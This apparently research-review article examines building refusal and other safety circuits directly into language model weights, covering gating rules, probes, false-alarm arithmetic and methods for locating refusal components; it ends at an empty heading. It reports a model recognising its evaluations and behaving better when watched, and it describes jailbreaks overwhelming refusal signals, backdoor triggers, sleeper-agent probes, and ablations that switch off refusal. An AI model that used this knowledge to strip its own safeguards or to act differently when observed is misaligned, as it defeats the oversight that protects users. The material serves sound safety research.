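# Engineering Circuits That Implement Safety Properties Directly in Model Weights: Feasibility and Open Problems

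## What building a safety property into weights means

A safety property of a language model is a statement that is true of its behaviour across a range of inputs, for example that it refuses to help with building weapons or does not repeat personal data. Developers usually obtain such properties by training the model on examples of good answers, or rewarding it for them, until its own answers are acceptable. They do not choose which of the model's weights will be responsible for the property. In a smaller line of research, engineers decide what mechanism should produce the property and where in the model it should sit, and then write, edit or train it there. Such a mechanism is a circuit, which is a set of network components and the connections between them that together compute one identifiable function.

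### How a language model computes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. It does this mostly by multiplying and adding, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A large model has billions of weights, which start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and a program measures the error in the prediction. The program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows for each weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with the next piece of text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and models usually learn to refuse requests at this stage. As OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks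 through sparse circuits* (2025) puts it, developers "design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the usual picture of their inner workings comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back in. Part of each layer consists of attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. The rest consists of MLP neurons (for "multilayer perceptron"). A neuron reads the residual stream at one position only and, when active, adds a fixed vector to it, so that the neurons of a layer together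 contribute a sum

m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + m₃w₃ + …

in which each m is the strength of one neuron's activation and each w is that neuron's fixed vector. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, draw a consequence that matters for safety. Since a neuron cannot compare one token with another, it cannot find the harmful word in a request; attention heads must first bring that information to the position where the neuron reads.

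Each component adds its output to what earlier ones wrote, so that output stays available to all later components until something removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons remove what earlier layers wrote.

A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, often as a direction in the residual stream. If there is a direction for "this text is in French", the residual stream vector extends far along it when the text is French and hardly at all otherwise. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the features interfere with one another.

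OpenAI researchers trained small language models on Python code, forcing the vast majority of the weights to be zero, and found an unusually clean circuit that decides whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. Two neurons in the first layer turn the opening mark into two signals, one for the presence of any quotation mark and one for its type. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the presence signal to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit still did the task after the researchers removed the rest of the network, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. However, the models are far smaller than commercial ones, and large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

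### Training a behaviour in and building it in

Training a behaviour into a model specifies an outcome, and any weights that give the right answers on the training examples will do, even if they give them for the wrong reasons. The interpretability company Goodfire gives an example in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). A model trained on texts that do arithmetic in the voice of a pirate gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time, because the examples contained both lessons and nothing in the procedure marked one as unwanted. Safety training can fail in the same way if a model learns to refuse requests containing certain words when its developers meant it to refuse a certain kind of help.

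Building a behaviour into a model's weights means specifying the mechanism and its location as well as the behaviour itself. This does not require writing every weight by hand. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the method, describes a wide range of options between accepting whatever algorithm training finds and programming the entire algorithm oneself. Research on safety circuits falls at several points in that range.

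One way to build a safety property into weights is to edit a circuit the model already has. Chu and colleagues identified attention heads and neurons that take part in refusal and multiplied their output weights by constants to strengthen their effect, with no further training. Another way is to insert a new circuit. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, used formulas to calculate weights for exact arithmetic and Boolean logic, then added them to pretrained models without using any training examples. The third way is to train the model so that the function forms in a chosen place, for instance by gradient masking, which restricts the weights that a given example may update.

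In practice, researchers combine these methods. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, locate the components that matter for refusal, then fine-tune only those components' weights, so their method is partly an edit and partly localized training.

Building a safety property into weights differs from two more common forms of control, filters and activation steering, which leave the model's weights unchanged. A filter is a separate program, often a second model, that inspects the prompt or the answer and blocks disallowed content. Activation steering uses extra code to add a vector to the model's residual stream while it generates each response. Kasliwal and colleagues object that steering adds overhead to every response and that the extra code complicates deployment, whereas an edited model is an ordinary file of weights that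 any standard software can run. Building the property into the weights also affects security, because anyone who obtains an open model's weights can leave out the filter and the steering code. A circuit in the weights comes with the file, although they can still try to train it away.

### A rule that one neuron can compute

One example of a safety property is the policy "refuse when a request belongs to category X and carries no authorisation", where X might be writing software exploits. Real policies have this form. For example, OpenAI's Daybreak programme reduces refusals for cybersecurity work by users OpenAI has vetted, and an API request to its model GPT-6.1 Terra that omits the access setting gets the standard safeguards.

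Let x equal 1 if the request belongs to the category and 0 if it does not, and let a equal 1 if the request carries authorisation and 0 if it does not. A single neuron can then compute

g = ReLU(x − a)

where ReLU, a standard function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The value g is the signal to refuse.

| Request | x | a | x − a | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
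| Outside the category, no authorisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside the category, authorised | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| In the category, authorised | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In the category, no authorisation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last case triggers the signal. The ReLU is needed for the second row, where an authorised user asks a harmless question. Without it, the signal would be −1, an unintended push away from refusal.

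The logic is trivial, but supplying its inputs is difficult. No entry in the residual stream is labelled x, so the engineer has to find or create a direction that tracks membership in the category under every wording, and another that tracks authorisation without responding to a user's mere claim to have it. Attention heads must then bring both signals to the same token position, because the neuron reads only from its own position.

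The signal g must also be strong enough to determine whether the model refuses. Suppose the neuron adds an amount c × g along a direction that favours refusal, while the rest of the model adds an amount s along the same direction, which is negative when the model would otherwise help. Ignoring the rescaling between layers, the model refuses if s + cg is greater than zero. With s = −4 and c = 10, an unauthorised request with g = 1 gives a total of 6, and the model refuses. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, might lower s to −12. The total is then −2 and the model complies, even though the neuron worked as designed. Raising c to 50 would fix this but cause a new problem, because real signals are rarely exactly 0 or 1. If a harmless question with s = −4 yields g = 0.1, the neuron adds 5 and the model refuses when the policy does not call for it, an error researchers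 call over-refusal.

The model may also answer an unauthorised request helpfully, because later layers can erase what the neuron wrote or produce the answer from information that never passes through it. For an authorised request, g is zero and the neuron adds nothing, so any refusal habits the model acquired in ordinary training remain, and it may still refuse.

A safety property built into weights therefore has to meet five requirements:

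1. The engineers have stated the property precisely enough to settle, for any given request, what the model should do.
2. They have located the mechanism and can point to the weights that compute it.
3. The mechanism causes the behaviour, so that switching it on or off while all else stays equal switches the behaviour on or off.
4. Nothing bypasses it: no other path through the network leads to the forbidden output while the mechanism is in place.
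5. It persists when someone later fine-tunes, compresses or otherwise changes the model.

The third and fourth are easy to confuse. OpenAI tested whether the quotation-mark circuit causes the model's behavior on a defined task, first by removing everything else and then by removing the circuit. Corresponding tests of a refusal circuit would show that the model refuses because of the circuit, but not that it never complies despite the circuit, which is a claim about every input anyone might try.

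### Origins of the idea and the dispute over it

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger gave an early account of the idea, calling it "deliberate design". Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, hoped that researchers would eventually build models based on an understanding of why they work, and so understand how they fail. Hubinger, who presents the account as his own interpretation, writes that Olah compared the field to people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood. They do not know what could go wrong with a bigger bridge until they see someone analyse a bridge's structure.

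John Wentworth proposed the boldest version in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He assumed that a capable AI contains a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to reach whatever goal it is given, and that the AI's internal concepts correspond to ones people use. With good enough interpretability tools, engineers could then find both the search process and the concept they want the AI to serve, such as "what the user intends", and rewire the search to aim at that concept. He called this "Just Retarget the Search". It would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that training produces a system with a different goal from the one its developers intended. He acknowledged that it would leave open which target to choose, and he did not think it robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

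Replies to the post disputed the first assumption. One commenter argued that search is slow and training favours efficiency, so a real system would rely mostly on shortcuts specific to its task. Another argued that redirecting the chess program Stockfish from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible would make its endgame tables useless and its rules for judging moves irrelevant. Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal; straight-line distance, for example, helps with any route through a maze. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* questions the other assumption, since a model's concepts for the things people care about could be very fuzzy even if they exist. The refusal rule is much more modest than Wentworth's proposal because it needs no search process, but the worry about fuzzy concepts applies to x as well as to "what the user intends".

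Advocates hope to gain safety that an engineer can inspect and predict. According to an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, studying a model's circuits lets researchers determine whether a statement about the model is true. A behavioural test, by contrast, covers only the inputs that someone thought to include. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the circuits researchers find are becoming simpler and more rigorously faithful to what the model computes.

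Sceptics doubt that the properties people care about reduce to circuits at all. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare a large model to the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracking individual molecules. A model's weights take up terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out rare cases, which are often where the risk lies. They cite a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers spent months finding the components used for one task, only for those components to perform worse when the task's format changed slightly. They would rather engineer safety at the level of representations, the patterns of activity across many neurons. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the company's team has given up the goal of complete reverse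 engineering, and it describes a case where far less was enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, in part because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers weakened that recognition with a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

These objections apply most directly to attempts to explain an entire model, and building one refusal circuit requires much less. An engineer can state a narrow rule, place it and show that it has an effect without understanding most of the network. The sceptics' argument applies again to the fourth requirement, because showing that nothing bypasses the circuit means establishing something about all the rest of the network. Google DeepMind lists self-repair among the obstacles. When researchers switch off one component, others take over part of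 its work. An experiment can then make a component look less important than it is, and a path that seemed inactive during testing may carry the behaviour once conditions change.

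## Stating the property and finding a signal for it

### Condition, rule and action

An engineer can split any safety property into a condition, a rule and an action. The condition is a fact the decision depends on, such as whether a request is about writing software exploits. The rule turns one or more conditions into a decision, and the action is what the model then does. In the running example, x and a are the conditions, ReLU(x − a) is the rule, and the push towards refusal is the action.

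People can state some conditions exactly, as a formula, but can only give examples of others.

| Property | Condition | What settles whether it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Never output a certain password | The next token would complete that string | Comparing tokens |
| Never recommend a dose above a limit | The number is larger than the limit | Arithmetic, once something has extracted the number and its unit |
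| Refuse to write exploits without authorisation | The request belongs to the category | Judgement, though most people agree on most cases |
| Do not help anyone cause serious harm | The answer would make harm more likely | Judgement about events outside the conversation |
| Do not deceive the user | The model is trying to create a false belief | Facts about the model's internal state, under a disputed definition |

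### Conditions that a formula can state

The safety properties written for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, are exact in every part. The system looks up the positions and speeds of two aircraft in a two-gigabyte table and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table is too big for many aircraft, so engineers proposed approximating it with 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers and outputs five scores, one per advisory. Other researchers then wrote ten safety properties for the networks and found that 36 of the 45 violated at least one.

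Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, showed how to remove such violations without retraining. They write a property as "if P, then Q", where P is any statement about the input that a program can decide and Q is a constraint on the order of the output scores. Nine of the ten aircraft properties fit this form. One of them is roughly that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score. Here P is a set of numerical bounds on the distance, the angles and the speeds.

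Leino and colleagues add a layer after the network's last one to enforce the properties. For each input, the layer determines which properties apply and checks whether the scores satisfy them. If so, it leaves the scores unchanged. Otherwise, it searches for an order of the five advisories that satisfies every applicable property, prioritizing orders that keep the network's top choice first. It then reassigns the original scores to the advisories in that order.

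Take the property that "clear of conflict" must not score lowest when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. In the example Leino and colleagues work through, the layer satisfies it by requiring "clear of conflict" to outrank "weak right":

| Advisory | Network's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 300 |
| Weak left | 900 | 900 |
| Weak right | 300 | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | 100 |
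| Strong right | 500 | 500 |

The five numbers are the same as before, and "weak left" is still the advisory the network recommends.

Leino and colleagues prove that the layer's output satisfies every property that applies, unless the properties contradict one another for that input, in which case the layer gives no output. All 45 corrected networks were therefore safe in this sense, and the layer added about a quarter of a millisecond per input. A rival method that builds the properties into training also made all 45 networks safe, but they gave the expected advisory only about 94% of the time, compared with 100% for the corrected networks. Leino and colleagues also prove that the layer keeps the network's top choice whenever some permitted order allows it. This proof is better evidence than the 100% score, because the original networks supplied the test's answers and no test point called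 for a change of top choice.

The proof holds whatever the network's weights are, so fine-tuning the network cannot break the guarantee. Nothing can bypass the layer, because every output passes through it. The layer therefore meets two of the hardest requirements for a safety circuit, but only while it stays attached. Someone with a copy of the model file could delete the layer as easily as they could remove a filter.

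A language model also scores each possible next token, so engineers could try the same approach there. Suppose the property is that the model never writes out a payment card number. The last digit is a check digit, so after the first fifteen digits, only one choice for the sixteenth makes the number valid. P is "the last fifteen characters are digits", and Q is "the completing digit does not have the highest score". If each digit is its own token and the program always picks the highest-scoring token, the model can never complete a valid card number in digits.

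But most systems pick tokens partly at random, so their developers would have to set the completing digit's probability to zero instead of lowering its rank. The rule would also interfere with about one in ten harmless sixteen-digit numbers, which pass the check by chance, and it would miss card numbers spelled out in words. The developers wanted to protect personal data, but the formula, though exact, only describes a string of digits.

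### Proposals for AI with guaranteed safety

The aircraft properties mention only a network's input and output, but whether "the aircraft never collides" is true also depends on the wind and the other pilot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives a framework for properties like this one. A guaranteed safe system has a safety specification, which states the property, and a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then provides a quantitative assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model need only include every future effect that bears on the specification, and it should err on the side of caution where possible.

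*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several research programmes with this aim. One would extract algorithms that a network has learned and rewrite them as formally verified code, which is close to what a safety circuit needs. But this would work for only some of a network's abilities. The *Consensus* gives the example of a physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket and can usually program the method, but cannot program the image processing by which she recognises her mother.

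People can recognise the properties they most want from a language model, but they can't define them formally. For example, nobody has a formula that determines whether a text would help someone cause serious harm. An engineer could define "harmful" as scoring above 0.5 on a certain trained classifier, and might then prove that the model always refuses requests that meet this definition. The proof would be sound, but it would only cover the classifier's scores. Engineers would still have to test whether those scores match what people mean by harm.

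Supporters of guaranteed safety have two partial answers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows a distribution over several specifications, so engineers need not commit to a single definition of harm, though they must still write down each candidate. The Singapore document treats verified code as a form of capability reduction. A system confined to what it can express in such code would do less, but people could check what it did. That may suit a power station controller, but it does not suit a general assistant, which users value for handling requests that nobody specified in advance. For such a model, at least some conditions have to come from learned signals.

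### Sources of a learned signal

An engineer can get x, the signal that a request belongs to the category, from a trained probe, a sparse autoencoder or a single neuron.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To make one, the engineer collects requests labelled as inside or outside the category, runs them through the model and records the residual stream vector h at some layer. The engineer then fits a vector v and a number b so that v·h + b is high on requests inside the category and low on the others. A neuron's input weights compute the same kind of weighted sum, so the engineer can copy this linear probe into a new neuron with some rescaling.

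Researchers have tried probes even for conditions as hard to define as intent. Anthropic built linear "defection detectors" for sleeper agents, models that its researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. They hoped that a model acting deceptively would almost inevitably represent the deception in its activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating on the task, and reports a clear internal signal for it. Researchers can label examples of cheating on a test, and they knew when the sleeper agents would misbehave because they had designed the trigger. They have no such labels for deception that arises unintentionally in training, so they can't be sure that a probe trained on staged cases would detect it.

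A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People or other models then describe each feature from the texts that activate it. In the standard design, a feature's strength is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so an engineer can copy a single feature into a neuron without the rest of the autoencoder.

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared the two sources on prompts related to biological weapons. They trained one set of classifiers on autoencoder features and another on raw activations, using synthetic prompts. On a test set they had translated into other languages and encodings, the feature classifier reached an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than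 a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On human-written prompts, raw activations did slightly better in the larger of the two models. Bricken and colleagues called the results preliminary and considered raw activations a strong baseline.

Their more useful finding came from reading the features. One that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics, which were more common in the harmless prompts of the synthetic training data. Bricken and colleagues took 300 harmful prompts and made three versions of each, adding a different ending of this kind to each version, such as a request for an abstract and keywords. Both kinds of classifier rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. The raw-activation classifier had learned the same false cue, but nobody could have seen this by looking at its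 weights.

Using a single neuron as the signal takes the least extra computation because the model already computes its activation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for over 100 features in seven models. It found neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to higher-level features of the context, while early layers spread many features over combinations of neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) used the activations of a set of "safety neurons" to predict, before the model generated any text, whether its response would contain harmful content.

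In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors without using any labelled examples. The work, done partly in Anthropic's fellowship programme, used models with public weights. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated each one most, automatically written descriptions of it, and readouts of what it adds to the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search or a search for similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore usually the better choice when labels exist, and a neuron is most attractive for a category so new that nobody has collected any.

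Researchers dispute how far individual neurons make sense as units. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) argues that neurons make more sense as units than earlier work assumed, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) agree in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron responds to, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. A safety detector has to make harder distinctions, such as telling a request for a working exploit from a student's question about how exploits work.

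Labels can also be used to find a signal in neurons. *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns* (2026) fitted the same simple readout to different parts of three models that process video, to detect events such as violence. Reading the neurons of the last layer gave an AUC 1.44 to 2.29 percentage points higher than reading the residual stream there. One possible reason is that a layer usually has several times more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, which gives the readout more features to use.

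A circuit inside the model could not use that signal, because nothing remains to be influenced after the last layer. An outside monitor can read any layer, but a circuit needs x to exist early enough for later layers to act on it. The position in the text where x is read also matters. Bricken and colleagues got their best results on synthetic prompts by taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and on human-written prompts by reading only the last token. A circuit that uses the highest value over a whole prompt also needs attention heads to collect it.

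The other input, a, does not have to be learned. A developer's server can check whether an account has authorisation and insert a reserved token that users cannot type, so the condition is exact. This is much safer than relying on a neuron that responds to text about credentials. Given only descriptions of neurons, the agents in the study by Tigges and colleagues wrote passages that activated them more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text. If a were learned, an attacker who could activate it this way would cancel x and switch off the refusal.

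### False alarms when harm is rare

A detector can look accurate and still be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. If the model refuses whenever the detector fires, it refuses 1,094 requests, and only 95 of those refusals, about 9%, are correct.

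In general, if a share p of requests is harmful, and the detector flags a share t of the harmful requests and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of refusals that are correct is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Catching more harmful requests hardly helps, because even with t at 100%, only about 9% of refusals would be correct. To make nine refusals in ten correct, the engineer would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,500. An engineer can't tell from an AUC whether a detector can do this, because an AUC averages over all thresholds and only the strictest ones matter here. The share of correct refusals also depends on how common harmful requests are. On a service where 1 request in 20 is harmful, 83% of the original detector's refusals would be correct.

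Placing an exact rule after the detector does not remove these errors. The gate in the running example depends on the request only through x and a. If a harmful request in an unfamiliar cipher produces the same x and a as a question about baking bread, it also produces the same g, whatever the gate's weights. The engineer can add a threshold, for example ReLU(x − a − 0.3), so that weak signals have no effect. This would prevent a false alarm with x = 0.1, but it would also let through a harmful request with x = 0.2.

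Even the self-correcting layer has this limit. Leino and colleagues also applied it to networks that sort photographs into 100 classes, grouped into 20 broader categories. The property required the five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same category as the network's top choice. An uncorrected network violated it on about 98% of inputs, and the corrected one never did. But the property depends on the network's own prediction. If the network mistakes a maple for a bridge, the layer ranks four other man-made structures right after the bridge, and the output still satisfies the property.

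A rule can work better if it combines more signals. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reports on GAVEL, a research project that detects small elements in a model's activations, such as "create content" and "personal information", and combines them with logical rules to recognise threats like phishing. Its developers want people to share these rules openly, as security teams already do with malware-detection rules.

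Requiring two detectors to agree can greatly reduce false refusals if their errors are independent. If each detector catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, a rule that requires both to fire catches 90% of harmful requests and flags only 1 harmless request in 10,000. In the example with 100,000 requests, about 90% of refusals would be correct, compared with 9% for one detector. Real detectors seldom make independent errors, especially when they read the same model and learn from the same examples. The formatting endings that Bricken and colleagues wrote fooled both of their classifiers, and a rule requiring both to fire would have let almost all of those 900 prompts through.

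## Locating the safety circuits a trained model already has

A model that refuses harmful requests must already compute some signal of harm and act on it. Engineers who find the components that do this can strengthen them or connect new parts to them instead of building a circuit from scratch. The four main methods for finding these components are comparing pairs of prompts, computing attributions, learning a mask and transplanting weights. Each measures something slightly different, which accounts for much of the disagreement about where in the model refusal happens.

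### Comparing paired prompts

Chu and colleagues used 51 pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible. In one pair, the first prompt asks how to make a bomb from everyday items, and the second replaces "bomb" with "model". Any difference inside the network between the two runs must come from that one word.

They looked first for harmful-detection heads. An attention head gives each position it reads from a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A head's detection score is the extra weight it gives the changed word when that word is harmful:

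D = average over pairs of (weight on "bomb" − weight on "model")

Both weights are taken at the last token of the prompt. A head that gives "bomb" a weight of 0.40 and "model" a weight of 0.05 scores 0.35 on this pair.

To find the components that produce the refusal, Chu and colleagues let the model answer both prompts and calculated a refusal direction for each layer:

d = average over pairs of (mean residual stream during the harmful prompt's answer − mean during the neutral one's)

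They then took the vector that each head or neuron writes, averaged it over the answer to the harmful prompt, and computed the average's dot product with d. They called the highest-scoring heads refusal heads and the highest-scoring neurons safety neurons. Detection heads lie mostly in the early and middle layers, safety neurons in the middle and late layers, and refusal heads late in the network.

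These scores are only correlations. The direction d comes from the text of the answers, so a high-scoring neuron might simply help to word a refusal that other components have already triggered. Chu and colleagues therefore ran ablation tests. They switched off up to 5% of the attention heads or 3% of the neurons, starting with the highest scores, and measured how strongly the untouched refusal heads still wrote along d. The signal fell sharply in all six models, more so for neurons than for heads. It barely changed when they switched off the same number of components at random, averaged over ten draws. Switching off the top 1% of components also reduced the share of harmful requests that received safe answers under an automated jailbreak attack, from 75% to 2% in LLaMA-3-8B and from 54% to 40% in LLaMA-2-7B.

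Ablation can't show that the signal travels from the detection heads to the refusal heads, since both might depend on something earlier. To test this, Chu and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run into another. They ran the harmful prompt but replaced the detection heads' output with their output from the neutral partner. In five of the six models, this closed 20% to 35% of the gap in refusal signal between the two prompts. Copying the harmful output into the neutral run reproduced 39% to 71% of the gap. In the sixth model, LLaMA-3, the figures were 0.7% and 18%.

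The detection heads therefore feed the refusal heads in most of these models. But replacing the detection heads' output with their output on a harmless prompt leaves at least 65% of the gap, so other components must carry much of the signal. A mechanism that relied on these heads alone would not meet the requirement that nothing bypasses it.

The heads respond to harm, not just to difficulty. In Qwen3-4B, the detection heads' signal averaged 0.276 on harmful prompts, 0.082 on harmless prompts written to look harmful, and 0.019 on maths problems. LLaMA-2's refusal heads were less selective, at 0.235 on harmful prompts and 0.145 on harmless prompts written to look harmful.

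Chu and colleagues also repeated the selection five times, each time with a random 80% of the pairs. They measured overlap as the number of components in both selections divided by the number in either. Average overlap ranged across models from 0.79 to 0.97 for refusal heads and from 0.72 to 0.91 for safety neurons; they gave no figure for detection heads. Any two of these samples share more than half of the 51 pairs, so the result doesn't depend on a few prompts, but using prompts written in another style might still lead to a different selection.

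### Attribution along a path between two runs

Chu and colleagues had to decide in advance what a safety component looks like. Attribution avoids that decision by estimating how much the output would change if each component's activation were replaced with its activation from another run. Activation patching measures this change directly, but it needs a separate run for each component, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

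Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with one gradient calculation. In the form given in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a component's score is

(a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a

where a is its activation in the original run, a′ is its activation in the other run, and L is a measure of the output. According to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for the whole network.

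*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes how the shortcut fails when a neuron is saturated. Suppose the refusal signal rises one-for-one with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 3 in the original run and 0 in the other, replacing the 3 with the 0 would lower the signal by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the EAP score is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, and the neuron looks irrelevant.

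EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) fixes this by averaging the gradient over many points on a straight path between the two inputs. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the third of the path where the activation is below 1, and zero on the rest. The average is 1/3, so the score is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which is correct. In real networks the result is still an approximation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that EAP-IG circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour better than EAP circuits on many tasks, though circuits found by activation patching sometimes did even better.

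Kasliwal and colleagues applied EAP-IG to refusal as follows:

1. They took a harmful prompt and added the opening words of a refusal to one copy and the opening words of a helpful answer to another.
2. They ran the model on both copies.
3. They defined L as the distance between the next-token probabilities in the refusal run and those in a run partly shifted towards the helpful one.
4. They scored the output of every MLP neuron, averaged the size of the scores over many prompts, and kept the top 15% or 20% across all layers.

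A single gradient would be useless here. The distance is at its minimum, zero, on the refusal run, so its gradient there is zero for every component.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the selected neurons were dense in layers 1 to 6 and in the last layer, and sparse in between. Kasliwal and colleagues selected neurons separately for crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content. Any two selections overlapped by 0.57 on average, compared with about 0.11 for random selections of a fifth of the neurons. The model therefore seems to use many of the same neurons to refuse all five kinds of request.

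However, the method reveals little about how the model detects harm. Both runs begin with the same harmful prompt, and the model computes each token's activations without using later tokens. Every component therefore has the same activations over the prompt in both runs, so a′ − a is zero there and the whole score comes from the opening words of the answer. The selected neurons are the ones that matter for continuing a refusal once it has begun. The early layers may rank highly only because the two openings use different words.

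### Learning a sparse mask

Scoring components one at a time can miss a group that only works together. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches for the whole group at once by learning a mask, a list of the components that belong to the circuit. The method gives each component a number, squeezes it to between 0 and 1, and rounds it to "in" or "out". Rounding has no useful gradient, so the method rounds when it runs the model but ignores the rounding when it computes gradients. Training adjusts only the mask, not the model's weights. It favours small selections where the model refuses harmful requests when it runs on the selected components alone and complies with those requests when it runs on only the remaining ones.

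Yu and colleagues first tried this on backdoors they had planted through fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse any request containing a certain phrase. Removing 0.42% of its neurons reduced these refusals from 100% to at most 0.4%, and the model's scores on general tests barely changed.

For ordinary refusal, Yu and colleagues removed 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, rose from 0.8% to 96.9%. On a benchmark they had not used in the search, it rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 69.7% to 64.2%, so the removed components also had other functions. They did not compare this with removing the same number of components at random.

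Yu and colleagues also report a circuit that is enough for refusal by itself, with an attack success rate of 0%. It contains 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, so it cannot be the same set as the one they removed. The 0% rate is weak evidence that the circuit is sufficient, because a network that writes nonsense also gives no harmful answers. They point out this problem in another test, where a badly damaged model scored 0%.

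*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same method to look for refusal circuits in models that have had no safety training. The two papers share a lead author, so they are not independent evidence. Such models refuse some harmful requests, perhaps a sixth to a half depending on the model. The researchers searched only MLP neurons and found circuits made up of less than 1% of them. On their own, these circuits refused every harmful request in a test set, while the rest of the network refused none.

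The training used only harmful requests, so a circuit that refuses everything would pass this test. Ablation is more informative. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Intact | Circuit removed | Equally many random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61 | 0.6 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36 | 0.6 | 42 |

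The evidence is clearest for Llama. In Qwen, removing random neurons also stopped most refusals, so part of the effect of removing the circuit may come from general damage to the model. The researchers tried only one random selection of neurons per model. The Mistral model in this test had already been trained to follow instructions, so it is poor evidence about models before alignment.

When Yu and colleagues ran the *SafeEvo* search several times on the same model, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 0.26 on average. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 41% of their neurons. This is far above the overlap of about 0.004 expected by chance, but it means that no single list of neurons is *the* refusal circuit. Yu and colleagues conclude that the network implements refusal redundantly, but removing one circuit reduced refusals to almost zero, which should not happen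 if the others were true backups. More likely, the circuits share an essential core and differ in neurons that can substitute for each other.

The researchers also followed a circuit through safety training, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78 over the run. The drift may be real, but because the search has so many acceptable answers, it could also find different circuits in a model that was not changing.

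### Transplanting weights from an aligned model

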